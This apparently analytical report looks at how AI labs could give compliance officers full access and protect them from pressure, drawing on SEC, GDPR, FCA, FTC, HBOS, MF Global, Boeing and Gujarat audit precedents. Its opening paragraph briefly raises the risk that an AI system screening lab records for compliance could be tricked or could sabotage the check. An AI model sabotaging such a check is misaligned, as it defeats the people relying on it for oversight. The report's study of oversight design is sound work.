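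AI could help compliance officers check more of a lab's work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having an AI system screen code, experiment logs and research documents, and pass on only the findings relevant to compliance. Human inspectors would then see few of the lab's secrets. But somebody must verify that the right screening took place every time, and that the AI was competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the check. For now, AI screening looks more useful for deciding which compartments officers should visit than for replacing the visits.

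### Interviewing people alone

Some facts are not written down, and the people who know them may not be researchers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists who might know about a large computing facility that a developer had failed to declare. Besides the engineers who use it, the list includes maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and employees in finance, procurement and legal departments. In the compute case, the person who arranged the rental could tell an officer which team had asked for the machines.

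A company may want a manager or lawyer present at interviews to correct mistakes and protect legally privileged advice. But an employee who has to criticise a project in front of its leader will probably say less. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may also keep a "code of silence" about compliance concerns, whether or not anyone tells them to. The officer should be able to speak to anyone alone, though the employee should be free to bring an adviser of their choice.

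Colleagues can see who goes in for a private interview. If the officer calls people only when something is wrong, a summons identifies the likely source of a complaint. Regular interviews with randomly chosen staff would solve much of this problem, because an officer who talks to ten people each week can add an eleventh without attracting much attention.

### Logging refusals and delays

Some refusals will be legitimate. A lab might hold privileged legal advice, or do classified work for a government that has not cleared the officer. US law addresses a similar conflict at the Defense Department, where an inspector general investigates waste, abuse and wrongdoing. The Secretary of Defense may block these investigations on national security grounds if they involve certain sensitive matters, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. *Safety Features for a Centralised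 AGI Project* (2025) suggests that this inspector general might oversee a government-contracted project to build very advanced AI. Inspectors general may report any "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety", which could include catastrophic AI risks, and they can redact strategic secrets from what they publish.

A lab could adopt the same arrangement. The chief executive could refuse an officer entry, but only in writing, and the refusal would go straight to the board's safety committee. The office's log would record when the officer asked for something, when it arrived, who held it up and what reason they gave. The log should include delays as well as refusals, since three weeks is long enough to move a training run or alter a folder's contents. Nobody, including the officers, should be able to delete an entry.

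The log also affects what the officer can conclude. Auditors distinguish "reasonable assurance", which rests on sufficient evidence, from "limited assurance", which is weaker. Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors who cannot get the technical evidence they need offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. An officer who had entered 44 of 45 compartments and found no breach could say so only about those 44. The last one might be harmless, but an executive with something to hide would put it there.

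### The security cost of full access

Anyone who can open every compartment is an obvious target for theft, bribery or blackmail. If each of five officers independently had a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). If opening a compartment took two officers, a thief would need to compromise at least two of the five, and the chance of that would be about 0.1%. But the risks may not be independent, because a spy who got into the office's shared computer system could compromise all five officers at once.

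Three common safeguards are two-person access, on-site reading rooms and monitored sessions, in which the officer works on a system that records every file opened. Gomez and colleagues describe a strict version of the reading room, with a computer that has no outside network, clipboard, external drives or screen capture, and a secure room at the lab's headquarters for the most sensitive items.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Cost to the inquiry |
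|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person access | Theft by one corrupt or coerced officer | Collusion between two officers | A reluctant partner can block or slow the work |
| On-site reading room | Copying files or stealing them remotely | Whatever the officer remembers | Staff can see when the officer visits |
| Monitored session | Unnoticed browsing and bulk copying | Damage done before anyone checks the record | Whoever reads the record learns what the officer is investigating |

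Monitored sessions are probably the best default, because they let an officer view material at any hour without asking anyone. The people who read the session records should report to the board committee, not to the projects under examination. A reading room suits training methods, because a rival could use them after seeing a few pages. A lab could reserve two-person access for model weights and the keys that protect them, because a single theft there would do the most damage. The second person should come from the officer's own office, since a security manager who answers to the chief executive could block access by being unavailable.

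The easiest precaution is to leave the weights out of the officer's ordinary access. The compute case relies on a job log, an invoice and a model's history, none of which would let a thief run the model. Gomez and colleagues also suggest verifying cryptographically that the model a lab deployed is the same one it tested for safety. An officer could do this by comparing short digital fingerprints of the two files, which would differ if anyone had altered the weights. The officer would keep the right to enter every compartment, and could open the one that holds the weights, with a colleague present, if the fingerprints didn't match.

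### Seeded tests

Officers' access can appear complete and still have gaps. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) quotes the surveillance court's demand, after the NSA's failures, for a sworn statement that the agency had tested any technological fix and shown that it worked. A lab can test its officers' access with a seeded test, planting a harmless, pre-arranged sign of a breach to see whether the compliance office finds it. Anthropic's 2024 security plan included a similar measure, decoys such as fake model weights, but these were meant to catch intruders.

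An unregistered folder containing a dummy model, planted as a test, would show whether the officers can find a compartment that nobody has told them about. Two dummy job records planted in separate compartments, each below the cap but together above it, would show whether the officers compare records and recognise a breach. A director or an outside firm should choose the tests and keep a sealed, dated description of each one. Otherwise, an executive caught in a real violation could claim that it had been a test.

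An office can find every planted breach and still miss real ones. If it misses a share *m* of breaches, its chance of finding *n* planted ones in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. An office that misses 14% of breaches would find 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049), so by the usual 95% standard, 20 straight finds rule out only miss rates above about 14%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 straight finds, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048 while 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051. If the office misses one planted breach, it needs to find 92 out of 93 to bring the limit below 5%.

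At one test a month, 59 tests would take almost five years, and by then the lab would have different compartments and probably different officers. At one a week they would take about 14 months, which is demanding but possible. The tests also have to be spread across the compartments. If a lab had 45 compartments and the tester chose one at random each time, each compartment would have about a 27% chance of getting none of the 59 tests. It would be better to visit every compartment once, in an unpredictable order, before returning to any. The tester should also count false alarms, since an office could find every plant by reporting everything that looked slightly odd.

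These figures apply only to breaches that resemble the planted ones. Someone hiding a real training run would try much harder than a tester who leaves a folder in an unusual place, so the office would probably miss a larger share of real breaches. A lab could make the test more realistic by asking a skilled engineer, with the board's permission, to spend a month hiding a dummy run as well as possible. It could do only a few such exercises a year, too few for a tight statistical bound, but if the officers missed even one dummy run, they would learn of a specific gap they could close.

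## How regulated industries appoint and protect compliance officers

An officer who can open every compartment still depends on the company for a salary and a job. Regulated firms have the same problem with the chief compliance officer (CCO), the executive who monitors whether the firm follows the rules. Some lawmakers and regulators limit who may dismiss the CCO, others limit the reasons for dismissal, and a few make the CCO personally answerable. An AI lab could put most of these provisions in its charter or in the officer's employment contract.

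### One regulator, two kinds of compliance officer

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees mutual funds, which pool investors' money, and the investment advisers who manage money for funds and other clients. The SEC release *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers* introduced a compliance rule for each, and both took effect in February 2004. Both require a chief compliance officer (CCO), but only the fund rule protects that person.

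The fund rule is Rule 38a-1, and FindLaw reproduces its text. It has four main protections:

- The fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the CCO's appointment and pay. Nobody can remove the CCO without the same approval.
- At least once a year, the CCO gives the board a written report covering every compliance matter the directors would reasonably need to know about.
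- At least once a year, the CCO meets the independent directors separately, without management.
- No officer, director or employee of the fund, its adviser or the firm that distributes its shares may coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the CCO.

The rule for advisers, Rule 206(4)-7, has no equivalent to any of these. It only requires an adviser to put someone it supervises in charge of its compliance policies, as FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices* shows. The SEC expects that person to be senior enough to make colleagues follow the policies, but the rule would let an adviser's chief executive dismiss the CCO without asking anyone.

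The SEC strengthened the fund rule after a scandal in which some advisers let favoured investors trade rapidly in and out of funds at the expense of other shareholders. In some cases compliance staff had noticed and raised the matter, but their own executives overruled them. Those staff may have had no access to the fund's directors. Fund managers asked to keep separate compliance managers at each company that served a fund. The SEC refused, because this would "balkanize responsibility for fund compliance" and cut directors off from the people who knew what was happening. An AI lab that gave each compartment its own compliance contact, with nobody above them who could see everything, would have the same problem.

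Two details in the release are worth copying. The SEC tells directors to check that the CCO receives any customary cost-of-living raise and full bonus, since managers can punish an officer without dismissing her. The SEC's first draft also limited the annual report to matters that had led to remedial action, but the SEC widened it after realising that a firm could keep a failure from the board by not fixing it. Anthropic's promise to notify its board promptly has a similar weakness, because it covers only substantiated reports.

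Most funds have no staff, so the CCO usually works for the adviser whose conduct she has to check. The SEC saw this conflict but decided that an outsider would do worse, because she would be "divorced from all fund operations" and would hear only what the adviser's senior managers chose to tell her. It relied on the board's power to dismiss the CCO to keep her honest. She would risk her job and probably her career only if the directors found out that she had hidden a serious failure.

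Rule 38a-1 does not protect the CCO from the board, which can remove her at any time if it loses confidence in her. That makes sense at a mutual fund, where the directors are supposed to represent the shareholders she protects. It makes less sense for a commitment between AI labs, because a lab's directors may have approved the training run that broke the commitment, and the people who need the officer's testimony work for a competitor.

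### The EU's data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to have a data protection officer, who monitors whether they follow the law. *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* requires the organisation to involve the officer early in every data protection issue and to provide resources and access to personal data and processing operations. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and is bound by confidentiality, but must also cooperate with the data protection authority. A lab's officer would need a similar exception to any confidentiality agreement.

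This protection depends on the employer's motive, and a company that wants to remove an officer for finding a breach will give some other reason, such as a reorganisation. Germany therefore went further and required employers to have "just cause" to remove an officer whose appointment is mandatory, meaning facts so serious that the employer cannot reasonably be expected to keep the person on until the notice period ends.

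In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered that German rule. The data protection officer at X-FAB, a semiconductor company, also chaired its works council, which represents the staff. The company removed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority, and later argued that the two roles conflicted. The court held that a country may require just cause even when a dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's tasks, but that this requirement must not keep someone in the post who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.

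The court also said that a conflict may exist if an officer's other duties would have them determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the officer has to review those independently. It left the German judges to decide whether chairing the works council had that effect. The equivalent rule at an AI lab would bar the officer from determining the objectives or methods of training and deployment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployments and helps write the policy, would probably break that rule.

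But a chief executive could also use a rule against conflicts of interest to remove an inconvenient officer, by asking her to help choose the next model's training methods and then declaring that she was no longer independent. An AI lab should let its officer refuse extra duties, and if a conflict does arise, it should first take away the new duty.

Some rules protect an officer against losing the office or losing the job, but not both. The European Commission's *Written Observations* (2025) describe a dispute in which the University of Liechtenstein dismissed its data protection officer without claiming just cause. The country's supreme court accepted in May 2024 that the university had needed just cause, but the constitutional court set that judgment aside in September. It held that the national just-cause rule covered removal from the office but not the end of an employment contract for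 unrelated reasons. The dispute then went to the EFTA Court, which interprets European rules for Liechtenstein, Iceland and Norway. German law protects both the office and the employment, and protects the employment for a year after the officer steps down. A lab's contract should do the same, because dismissal would also end the officer's access.

### Britain's personally accountable officer

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has some of the most complete rules on compliance officers. For banks and many investment firms, *SYSC 6.1 Compliance* requires a permanent compliance function with the authority, resources and expertise it needs, and "access to all relevant information". The firm's management body appoints and replaces the compliance officer. Compliance staff may not take part in the activities they monitor, and the method of setting their pay must not compromise their objectivity.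 If they detect a significant risk that the firm will break the rules, they report directly to the management body without waiting for the annual report.

The FCA adds in guidance that removing or disciplining the officer should often need the approval of most of the management body and most of its non-executive members. Covering discipline is useful because a formal warning can frighten an officer nearly as much as dismissal. But a firm is exempt from the rules on pay and on separate duties if it shows that they would be disproportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of its business. AI labs should not copy this exemption, because a lab with a few hundred employees could still train a dangerous model.

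The head of compliance holds a "senior management function", which regulators call SMF16. A regulator must currently approve people for these senior posts before they start, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). In October 2026 regulators proposed requiring only notification for some of these posts. Those listed in A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026) include the head of internal audit and the chairs of several board committees, but not the head of compliance.

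Approval makes a senior manager personally accountable. If the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area of responsibility, the regulator can take action against the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Travers Smith's *Reform Of The SMCR* (2026) describes a tightening in April 2026, under which senior managers could now breach their own conduct rules if they do not take reasonable steps to make sure the firm makes its required disclosures to the FCA.

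### Keeping compliance away from the lawyers

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary, general guidance on compliance programs in November 2023. The guidance is unusually firm that a compliance officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance departments. According to Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), the officer also should not give legal or financial advice or supervise anyone who does. Goodwin's *A Practical Look at OIG’s New Compliance Guidance* (2023) adds that the officer should report to the board or to the chief executive, and that an officer who reports to the chief executive should have independent access to the board.

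Under the guidance, the officer should also stay out of the work they review. Crowell & Moring's *OIG Issues Updated General Compliance Program Guidance* lists billing, coding, claims and contracting among the tasks to avoid. The officer should have the authority to review any pertinent document and interview anyone related to the organisation. This is closer to all-compartment access than anything in the SEC's rules, but someone still has to decide what is "pertinent", so an AI lab would do better to let its officer review any document.

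A company's lawyers are there to defend it, and they can often keep communications confidential under attorney-client privilege. A lab might find it natural to put its compliance officer under the general counsel, who already handles sensitive matters, but the officer's reports may then be written to protect the lab in court, and a rival is unlikely to be able to read them. The SEC holds that privilege does not apply to the reports its fund rule requires, because they are meant to be available to its staff. Even in health care, lawyers still oversee the compliance officer at 15% of organisations, according to the consultancy article *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*.

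### The Facebook order

A government can also write such protections for a single company. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a privacy case against Facebook, now Meta. The company paid $5 billion and accepted an order that required it to appoint compliance officers for its privacy program. A new privacy committee of independent directors had to approve these officers, and only the committee could remove them. The order also required a supermajority vote to remove the committee's members. This protection is important because the company's chief executive controls most of the votes.

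The officers had to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before the company introduced it. Every quarter they sent a report to the chief executive and an outside assessor, and the FTC could ask for a copy. The chief executive and the officers also had to sign separate certifications, each quarter that the company was following its privacy program and each year that it was following the whole order. Anyone who signed a false certification risked civil and criminal penalties. Because the certifications were separate, the chief executive could not sign on behalf of an officer who had refused.

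### The rules compared

| Post | Who appoints | Who can remove | What the officer may see | Who receives reports | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fund CCO (Rule 38a-1) | The board, with a majority of independent directors | Only the board, with the same majority | No general right of access | The board, at least yearly | None from the title alone |
| US adviser CCO (Rule 206(4)-7) | The adviser | The adviser | Not stated | Not stated | None from the title alone |
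| EU data protection officer | The organisation | The organisation, but not for doing the job; Germany requires just cause for mandatory officers | Personal data and processing operations | The highest level of management | None under Article 38 |
| UK head of compliance (SMF16) | The management body, with a regulator's approval | The management body; guidance favours a majority of non-executives | All relevant information | The management body, at least yearly and when a serious risk arises | Regulatory action for failing to take reasonable steps |
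| US health-care compliance officer (voluntary guidance) | The organisation | No binding limit | Any pertinent document; interviews with anyone | The board, or the chief executive with access to the board | None from the guidance |
| Facebook compliance officer (FTC order) | The company, with the privacy committee's approval | Only the privacy committee | Privacy reviews of new and changed products | The chief executive, an outside assessor and, on request, the FTC | Civil and criminal penalties for a false certification |

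To see how these clauses would work at an AI lab, suppose the officer in the invented compute case has found both training stages and the chief executive wants to suppress her report.

- He could dismiss her. Under the fund rule he would need the independent directors, and under the Facebook order he would have no say. Under the GDPR he could not dismiss her for the report, but she might have to show in court that the report was the reason.
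- He could leave her in the post and cut her bonus. Fund directors would have to approve the cut, and the GDPR forbids penalties as well as dismissals.
- He could offer her the leadership of the next training project. The British and European rules on conflicts would stop her from holding both posts, but not from accepting the promotion and leaving the office empty.
- He could tell the finance team to show her a summary that omits the rented machines. The fund rule forbids misleading the CCO, and the British rule gives compliance staff access to the invoice itself.
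- He could have the general counsel take over the inquiry and mark the report as privileged. The health-care guidance is the best model here, because it gives the officer her own authority to investigate and keeps her out of the legal department.

A lab would probably need clauses from several of these regimes to cover all five. The promotion is the hardest to block, because the officer may want it. A contract could require several months' notice and bar her from joining any project she had recently examined.

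### Should the officer be personally liable?

People who favour personal liability argue that it gives the officer leverage. An officer who could be fined or prosecuted for signing a false statement has a good reason to refuse, and managers who need her signature have a reason to let her investigate. The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* describes disciplinary action against senior managers and other individuals as a key deterrent. But the FCA's *Enforcement Guide* acknowledges that individuals contest such cases more strongly than companies do, and that the cases are harder to prove and take longer.

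Britain's experience does not settle whether this deterrence works. The accountability regime has applied to banks since 2016, but according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, regulators had brought no cases under the regime's main duty of responsibility by May 2026. Fear of a case may have made managers behave better. But a threat that regulators have not carried out in ten years is probably losing force, and officers have no decided case under that duty from which to learn what counts as reasonable.

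Opponents of liability expect it to drive good candidates away and encourage defensive paperwork. These risks depend on what the law punishes. Suppose a lab commits one minor breach a year and a competent office misses 14% of breaches. An office that caught all 20 breaches planted in a test could still have a miss rate of nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. Over five years, the office has about a 53% chance of missing at least one breach (1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 0.53). If the law punished every miss that came to light, able people would have good reason to refuse the job.

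None of the regimes in the table is that harsh. The SEC says that a CCO's title alone does not make her responsible for supervising others. Even a CCO who supervises people has a defence if the firm had reasonable procedures, she carried out her duties under them, and she had no reason to suspect a violation. This is a good argument for a witness who doesn't manage anyone. But the SEC also wants CCOs to have enough authority to compel compliance, and more authority can bring more liability.

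The worry about paperwork seems better founded. If an officer's liability depends on whether she took reasonable steps, she will want a record of each one, and an hour writing a memo may protect her better than an hour inspecting an awkward compartment. The evidence for this is indirect. Firms complain that the British regime is too focused on process, and regulators estimate that their October 2026 proposals would save about £2 billion over ten years. But the complaints are mainly about the yearly certification of less senior staff, so they are weak evidence of how liability affects compliance officers.

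A law that punished only deliberate lies would spare honest officers, but it would also give officers a reason not to look, because one who never opened the finance records could truthfully sign that she knew of no breach. A lab's officer should therefore face penalties for knowingly false statements and for refusing to look, but not for missing something after an honest search. Others could check whether she had looked by using evidence such as the log of compartments she entered and her results in seeded tests. An officer who made the required visits and still missed the rented machines would face no penalty, and the company could agree in advance to pay her legal costs.

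### What a company can adopt without a new law

A lab could adopt most of these protections now. The employment contract could set the officer's pay by a fixed formula, allow dismissal only for just cause, protect the officer for a year after leaving the post, and guarantee freedom from instructions and the right to refuse conflicting duties. The company's charter or bylaws could let only independent directors appoint or remove the officer, guarantee private meetings with them, and give the officer access to every compartment. A staff policy could make misleading the officer grounds for dismissal.

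Such promises offer limited protection, because if a lab breaks an employment contract, a court will usually award the officer money rather than her old job. A large lab could easily afford to pay, and the money would help her but not restore her as a witness inside the lab. A charter is usually harder to change than a policy because shareholders normally have to vote on the change, but this gives little protection where one person controls the votes. The Facebook order's supermajority rule is a better model for such a company.

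A lab also has to protect the officer from its own board. It could require the board to get an outside body's consent before removing her. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might fill that role, though its trustees might be reluctant to overrule directors they had elected. Labs in a shared commitment could also agree to tell one another within days when an officer leaves. They would not need to explain why, but a lab that lost three officers in a year would face questions.

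Other protections need the force of law:

- Only the state can fine or imprison someone for coercing the officer or for signing a false certification. A company can at most dismiss people and claim money from them.
- A regulator needs legal authority to veto an unsuitable appointment, as British regulators can.
- Only a law can bind people who have no contract with the lab. A lab could write a duty of candour into its agreement with the firm that rents it machines, but it could also leave that clause out.
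- A lab can waive legal privilege over the officer's reports, but without a law it remains free to claim privilege over the next one.

An enforceable promise to a public authority is a middle course. The FTC imposed its conditions on Facebook through a settlement, without a new law on compliance officers. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware already protect the powers of its safety committee. A lab could make similar commitments about its compliance officer, including a promise to notify the attorney general before removing the officer. But the protection would depend on the attorney general's willingness to enforce the commitments, and another lab could not compel enforcement.

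## How officers are captured or pressured, and what has helped

Contracts and charters can limit what a lab does to its compliance officer, but managers can still make her ineffective. They can dismiss her and give an unrelated reason, cut her off from the board, pressure her staff, or leave her office short of people and information. Even without pressure, she sometimes comes to see things as they do after a few years.

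### Dismissal: Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, from 2002 to 2005. He oversaw whether its executives followed the rules of the Financial Services Authority, then the financial regulator, and he reported to the finance director, according to a 2009 memorandum by Moore that Kamakura reprinted. Moore says he warned that the bank was "going too fast" in its selling and lending. He says the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004 after Moore took his research to the audit committee and the board. Crosby said the job had become redundant. Moore told The Herald that this was impossible, because the regulator required the bank to fill the post.

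The accountancy firm KPMG examined the dismissal and reported in April 2005 that Moore had not lost his job for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions", as quoted in Compliance Monitor. The bank's chairman called the report independent and said that the FSA regarded the matter as closed. But KPMG had audited HBOS since 2001, and domain-b's *Former HBOS CEO quits as UK's FSA chief* (2009) put KPMG's later fees from the bank at more than £11 million a year. Moore had himself been a KPMG partner until 2002. Sources also differ on who commissioned the report, with domain-b naming the chairman and *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* naming the FSA.

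HBOS came close to collapse in 2008 and had to merge with a rival, which supports Moore's warnings but doesn't prove that they cost him his job. It is more telling that in December 2004, a month after Moore says Crosby fired him, the FSA found that the bank's risk function still lacked the necessary influence over the business. The FSA had known of weaknesses there for two years.

A board or a rival lab should be suspicious when an officer leaves soon after an unwelcome finding and the officer and the lab give different reasons. Someone with no ties to either should then investigate. A lab could name that investigator in the officer's contract and set the fee in advance, since the two sides are unlikely to agree on a neutral person once a dispute has begun.

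### Sidelining and replacement: MF Global

MF Global, a commodities broker, went bankrupt on October 31, 2011, with a $1.6 billion shortfall in customer money. Its chairman and chief executive, Jon Corzine, had invested heavily in the bonds of troubled European governments. The chief risk officer, Michael Roseman, feared that the company would run short of cash if lenders demanded more collateral. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2012) reconstructed what happened to him and to his successor, Michael Stockman.

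| Date | Board's limit on the bond trades | What happened to the risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | $4 billion | Roseman questions the trades; Corzine hires a search firm to find a new risk officer |
| November 2010 | $4.75 billion | Corzine tells Roseman to report to the chief operating officer instead of the board |
| January 2011 | $4.75 billion | Corzine dismisses Roseman and appoints Stockman |
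| March 2011 | $5.8 billion | Stockman supports the increase |
| June 2011 | $8.5 billion | Stockman supports the increase if the finance chief can ensure enough cash |
| July 2011 | $8.5 billion | Stockman opposes any further increase and recommends hedging |

The committee's staff concluded that the change in November "effectively sidelined" Roseman and deprived the board of an independent view. The staff worked for the Republican majority (PBS Frontline, *House GOP Faults Corzine, Regulators for MF Global Collapse*, 2012), and Corzine was a former Democratic senator. Several of the dates come from Roseman or his lawyer. Corzine testified that the risk department continued to review the trades and that the board decided how much risk to accept. Stockman denied that he was a "yes man" (*Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges*).

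Stockman's later objections support him, but by the time he opposed further growth, the limit had risen by almost 80% since Roseman's last months in the post. Replacing an officer can help a chief executive even if the new officer isn't compliant, because a newcomer needs time to become worried.

At MF Global, Roseman lost his direct reporting line to the board two months before he lost his job, so a rule that protected only his job would have taken effect too late. A lab should require the same approval for changing an officer's reporting line as for removing her. It should also forbid executives to start looking for her successor without telling the independent directors. Search firms' contracts are easy to find, and MF Global signed one four months before it dismissed Roseman.

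### Pressure on staff who certify: Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough staff to review every aircraft, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers to inspect and certify on its behalf. Boeing has more than 1,000 of them. Like a lab's designated witnesses, they are paid by the company whose work they check.

In 2016, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an internal review found that about a third of employees in its certifying unit were concerned about interference, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Two MAX aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. In August 2020, the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million over alleged pressure at a Boeing plant in South Carolina. The FAA alleged that managers had harassed staff to inspect faster and threatened to replace them, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring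 Workers* (2020). Boeing also allegedly refused to interview a manager in the certifying unit for a promotion after that manager reported undue pressure.

Boeing said that it took such matters "with the utmost seriousness" and was improving the processes meant to keep these employees independent. It also reorganised the unit's management. An expert panel created by Congress then examined the result through more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of company documents. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, the reorganisation reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed. Some engineers officially had new supervisors but still reported to their old ones. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of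 how well the changes worked, but the company could not provide any.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed a further $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed one of its members to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards. Boeing had 30 days to respond (Michigan Public, 2025).

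Dismissal letters rarely mention this kind of pressure. Boeing's 2016 review suggests that a better way to detect it is an anonymous survey asking all certifying staff whether anyone has interfered with their work. A lab could have an outside firm run this survey each year and send the results directly to the board's safety committee. To remove the means of retaliation, the lab would have to stop managers from deciding the pay, rankings, promotions and assignments of officers who examine their projects.

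### Starving the office

An office can also fail because it lacks experienced people. The FAA panel judged that Boeing had enough certifying staff, but that their experience was declining. Experienced engineers had left or retired during the pandemic, and interviewees worried that nobody was replacing them. The FAA had a similar problem in its own oversight of the unit. Certifying engineers at distant sites felt isolated, and some parts of the company could not exchange information openly with them while an aircraft was being designed. The panel did not accuse Boeing of weakening the unit on purpose, but neglect can have the same effect and is harder to object to.

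Headcount is therefore a poor measure. A lab's board would learn more by tracking how long posts stay vacant, how many years the officers have served, and how long they wait for records. The office also has to grow with the company. If five officers can together audit ten compartments in depth each year, they cover 22% of a lab with 45 compartments. If the lab grows to 90 compartments and the office stays the same size, coverage falls to 11% without any budget cut. A lab could guard against this by setting the office's budget for several years as a fixed share of what it spends on training models. This would waste some money in years when spending on chips rises but the oversight work does not.

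Executives can withhold information by making decisions outside the channels an officer reviews. The House committee's staff found that Corzine acted as MF Global's chief trader in practice and settled the size of the bond portfolio directly with the board. A risk officer who saw every form sent to her department could still have missed the conversation in which that size was decided. At a lab, a small group of executives might similarly plan training runs in private messages. The officer should have access to those messages, and a run without written approval should count as a finding.

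### Slow capture

Slow capture is the hardest route to document, because inquiries usually start with a complaint and a captured officer doesn't complain. Even with the emails from MF Global, it is hard to tell whether it happened there. In February 2011 a director, Martin Glynn, warned Stockman of "tremendous pressure" to approve higher limits. A week later, Stockman supported a higher limit. In his memo to the board, he called the trades a unique opportunity, but also estimated that they could require between $297 million and $761 million in extra collateral. He might have given in to pressure, absorbed the outlook of his new colleagues, or weighed the odds honestly and got them wrong.

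The directors went through something similar. In June 2011 they asked to meet without management, and Corzine said outside the meeting that if he wasn't the "right guy" they should find someone else. They discussed their worries about the bonds and approved $8.5 billion, slightly more than the $8.4 billion he had asked for.

A lab can learn little from a single decision, so it would need to look for drift across many. Each year an outside reviewer could take the evidence from 20 closed cases, with the officer's conclusions removed, and decide them afresh. If the officer had dismissed 18 and the reviewer would have dismissed 12, the officer might be too lenient or the reviewer might not understand the technology. Either way, the board could discuss the cases on which they disagreed, of which there would be at least six. The main drawback is that the reviewer would need access to sensitive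 evidence.

### Why AI labs are a hard case

Much of the pay at AI labs comes in shares. Suppose an officer earns $400,000 a year and holds $8 million in company stock. A report that lowers the lab's value by 5% would cost her $400,000, a full year's salary. If a forbidden training run succeeded and raised the lab's value by 10%, she would gain $800,000. She would therefore have a financial reason to stay silent even if nobody threatened or rewarded her. If the lab is publicly traded, she may also be unable to sell her shares legally after she discovers a breach, because that would be insider trading.

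Few companies train frontier models, so an officer who loses her post has few places to use what she knows. Her most likely new employers are the rival labs that rely on her testimony. They might avoid hiring someone known for reporting her employer, which gives her a reason to stay quiet. Or they might be eager to hire her for what she has seen in every compartment, which gives her own lab a reason to distrust her.

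Belief in the mission may be harder to guard against than money. Many people join a lab because they think it is more careful than its competitors. An officer who shares that belief could sincerely conclude that reporting a small breach would make the world less safe, because the delay would help a less careful company. Rules on pay and dismissal would not change that reasoning. The best defence is to limit her job to establishing whether a breach occurred. Recruiting some officers from banking or aviation would also help, because they would be less attached to the lab, though they would take longer to recognise a technical breach.

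The race between labs adds a difficulty that Boeing's inspectors did not have. An inspector's refusal to sign delays an aircraft delivery, but if a lab's officer reports that her employer broke a shared commitment, the other labs may feel free to break it too. An officer who values the agreement therefore has a reason to hide small breaches. Labs could weaken this motive by agreeing in advance that a minor breach, if promptly reported and corrected, does not release the other labs from the commitment.

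### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on keeping overseers honest comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the 473 plants in the study were randomly assigned to the new rules.

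Under the old rules, a plant chose its auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. To check the reports, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. In the group under the old rules, 29% of auditors' reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it, where they would attract little attention.

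The new rules changed four things at once. All four have a rough equivalent at an AI lab.

| Change in the trial | Why it probably helped | Closest equivalent for a lab's officer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | A plant could not pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | An outside body chooses the officer from a list of qualified people |
| A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | The fee did not depend on the result and covered real measurements | Several labs pay into a common fund that employs their officers |
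| Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | An auditor who invented numbers risked discovery | A second officer repeats a random fifth of inspections |
| In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Accuracy paid better than leniency | The officer earns a cash bonus for good results in seeded tests |

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, a fall of 23 percentage points. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This suggests that the same people can behave differently under better incentives, which is encouraging for a lab. Duflo and colleagues present this comparison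 partly as a test of psychological research by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial.

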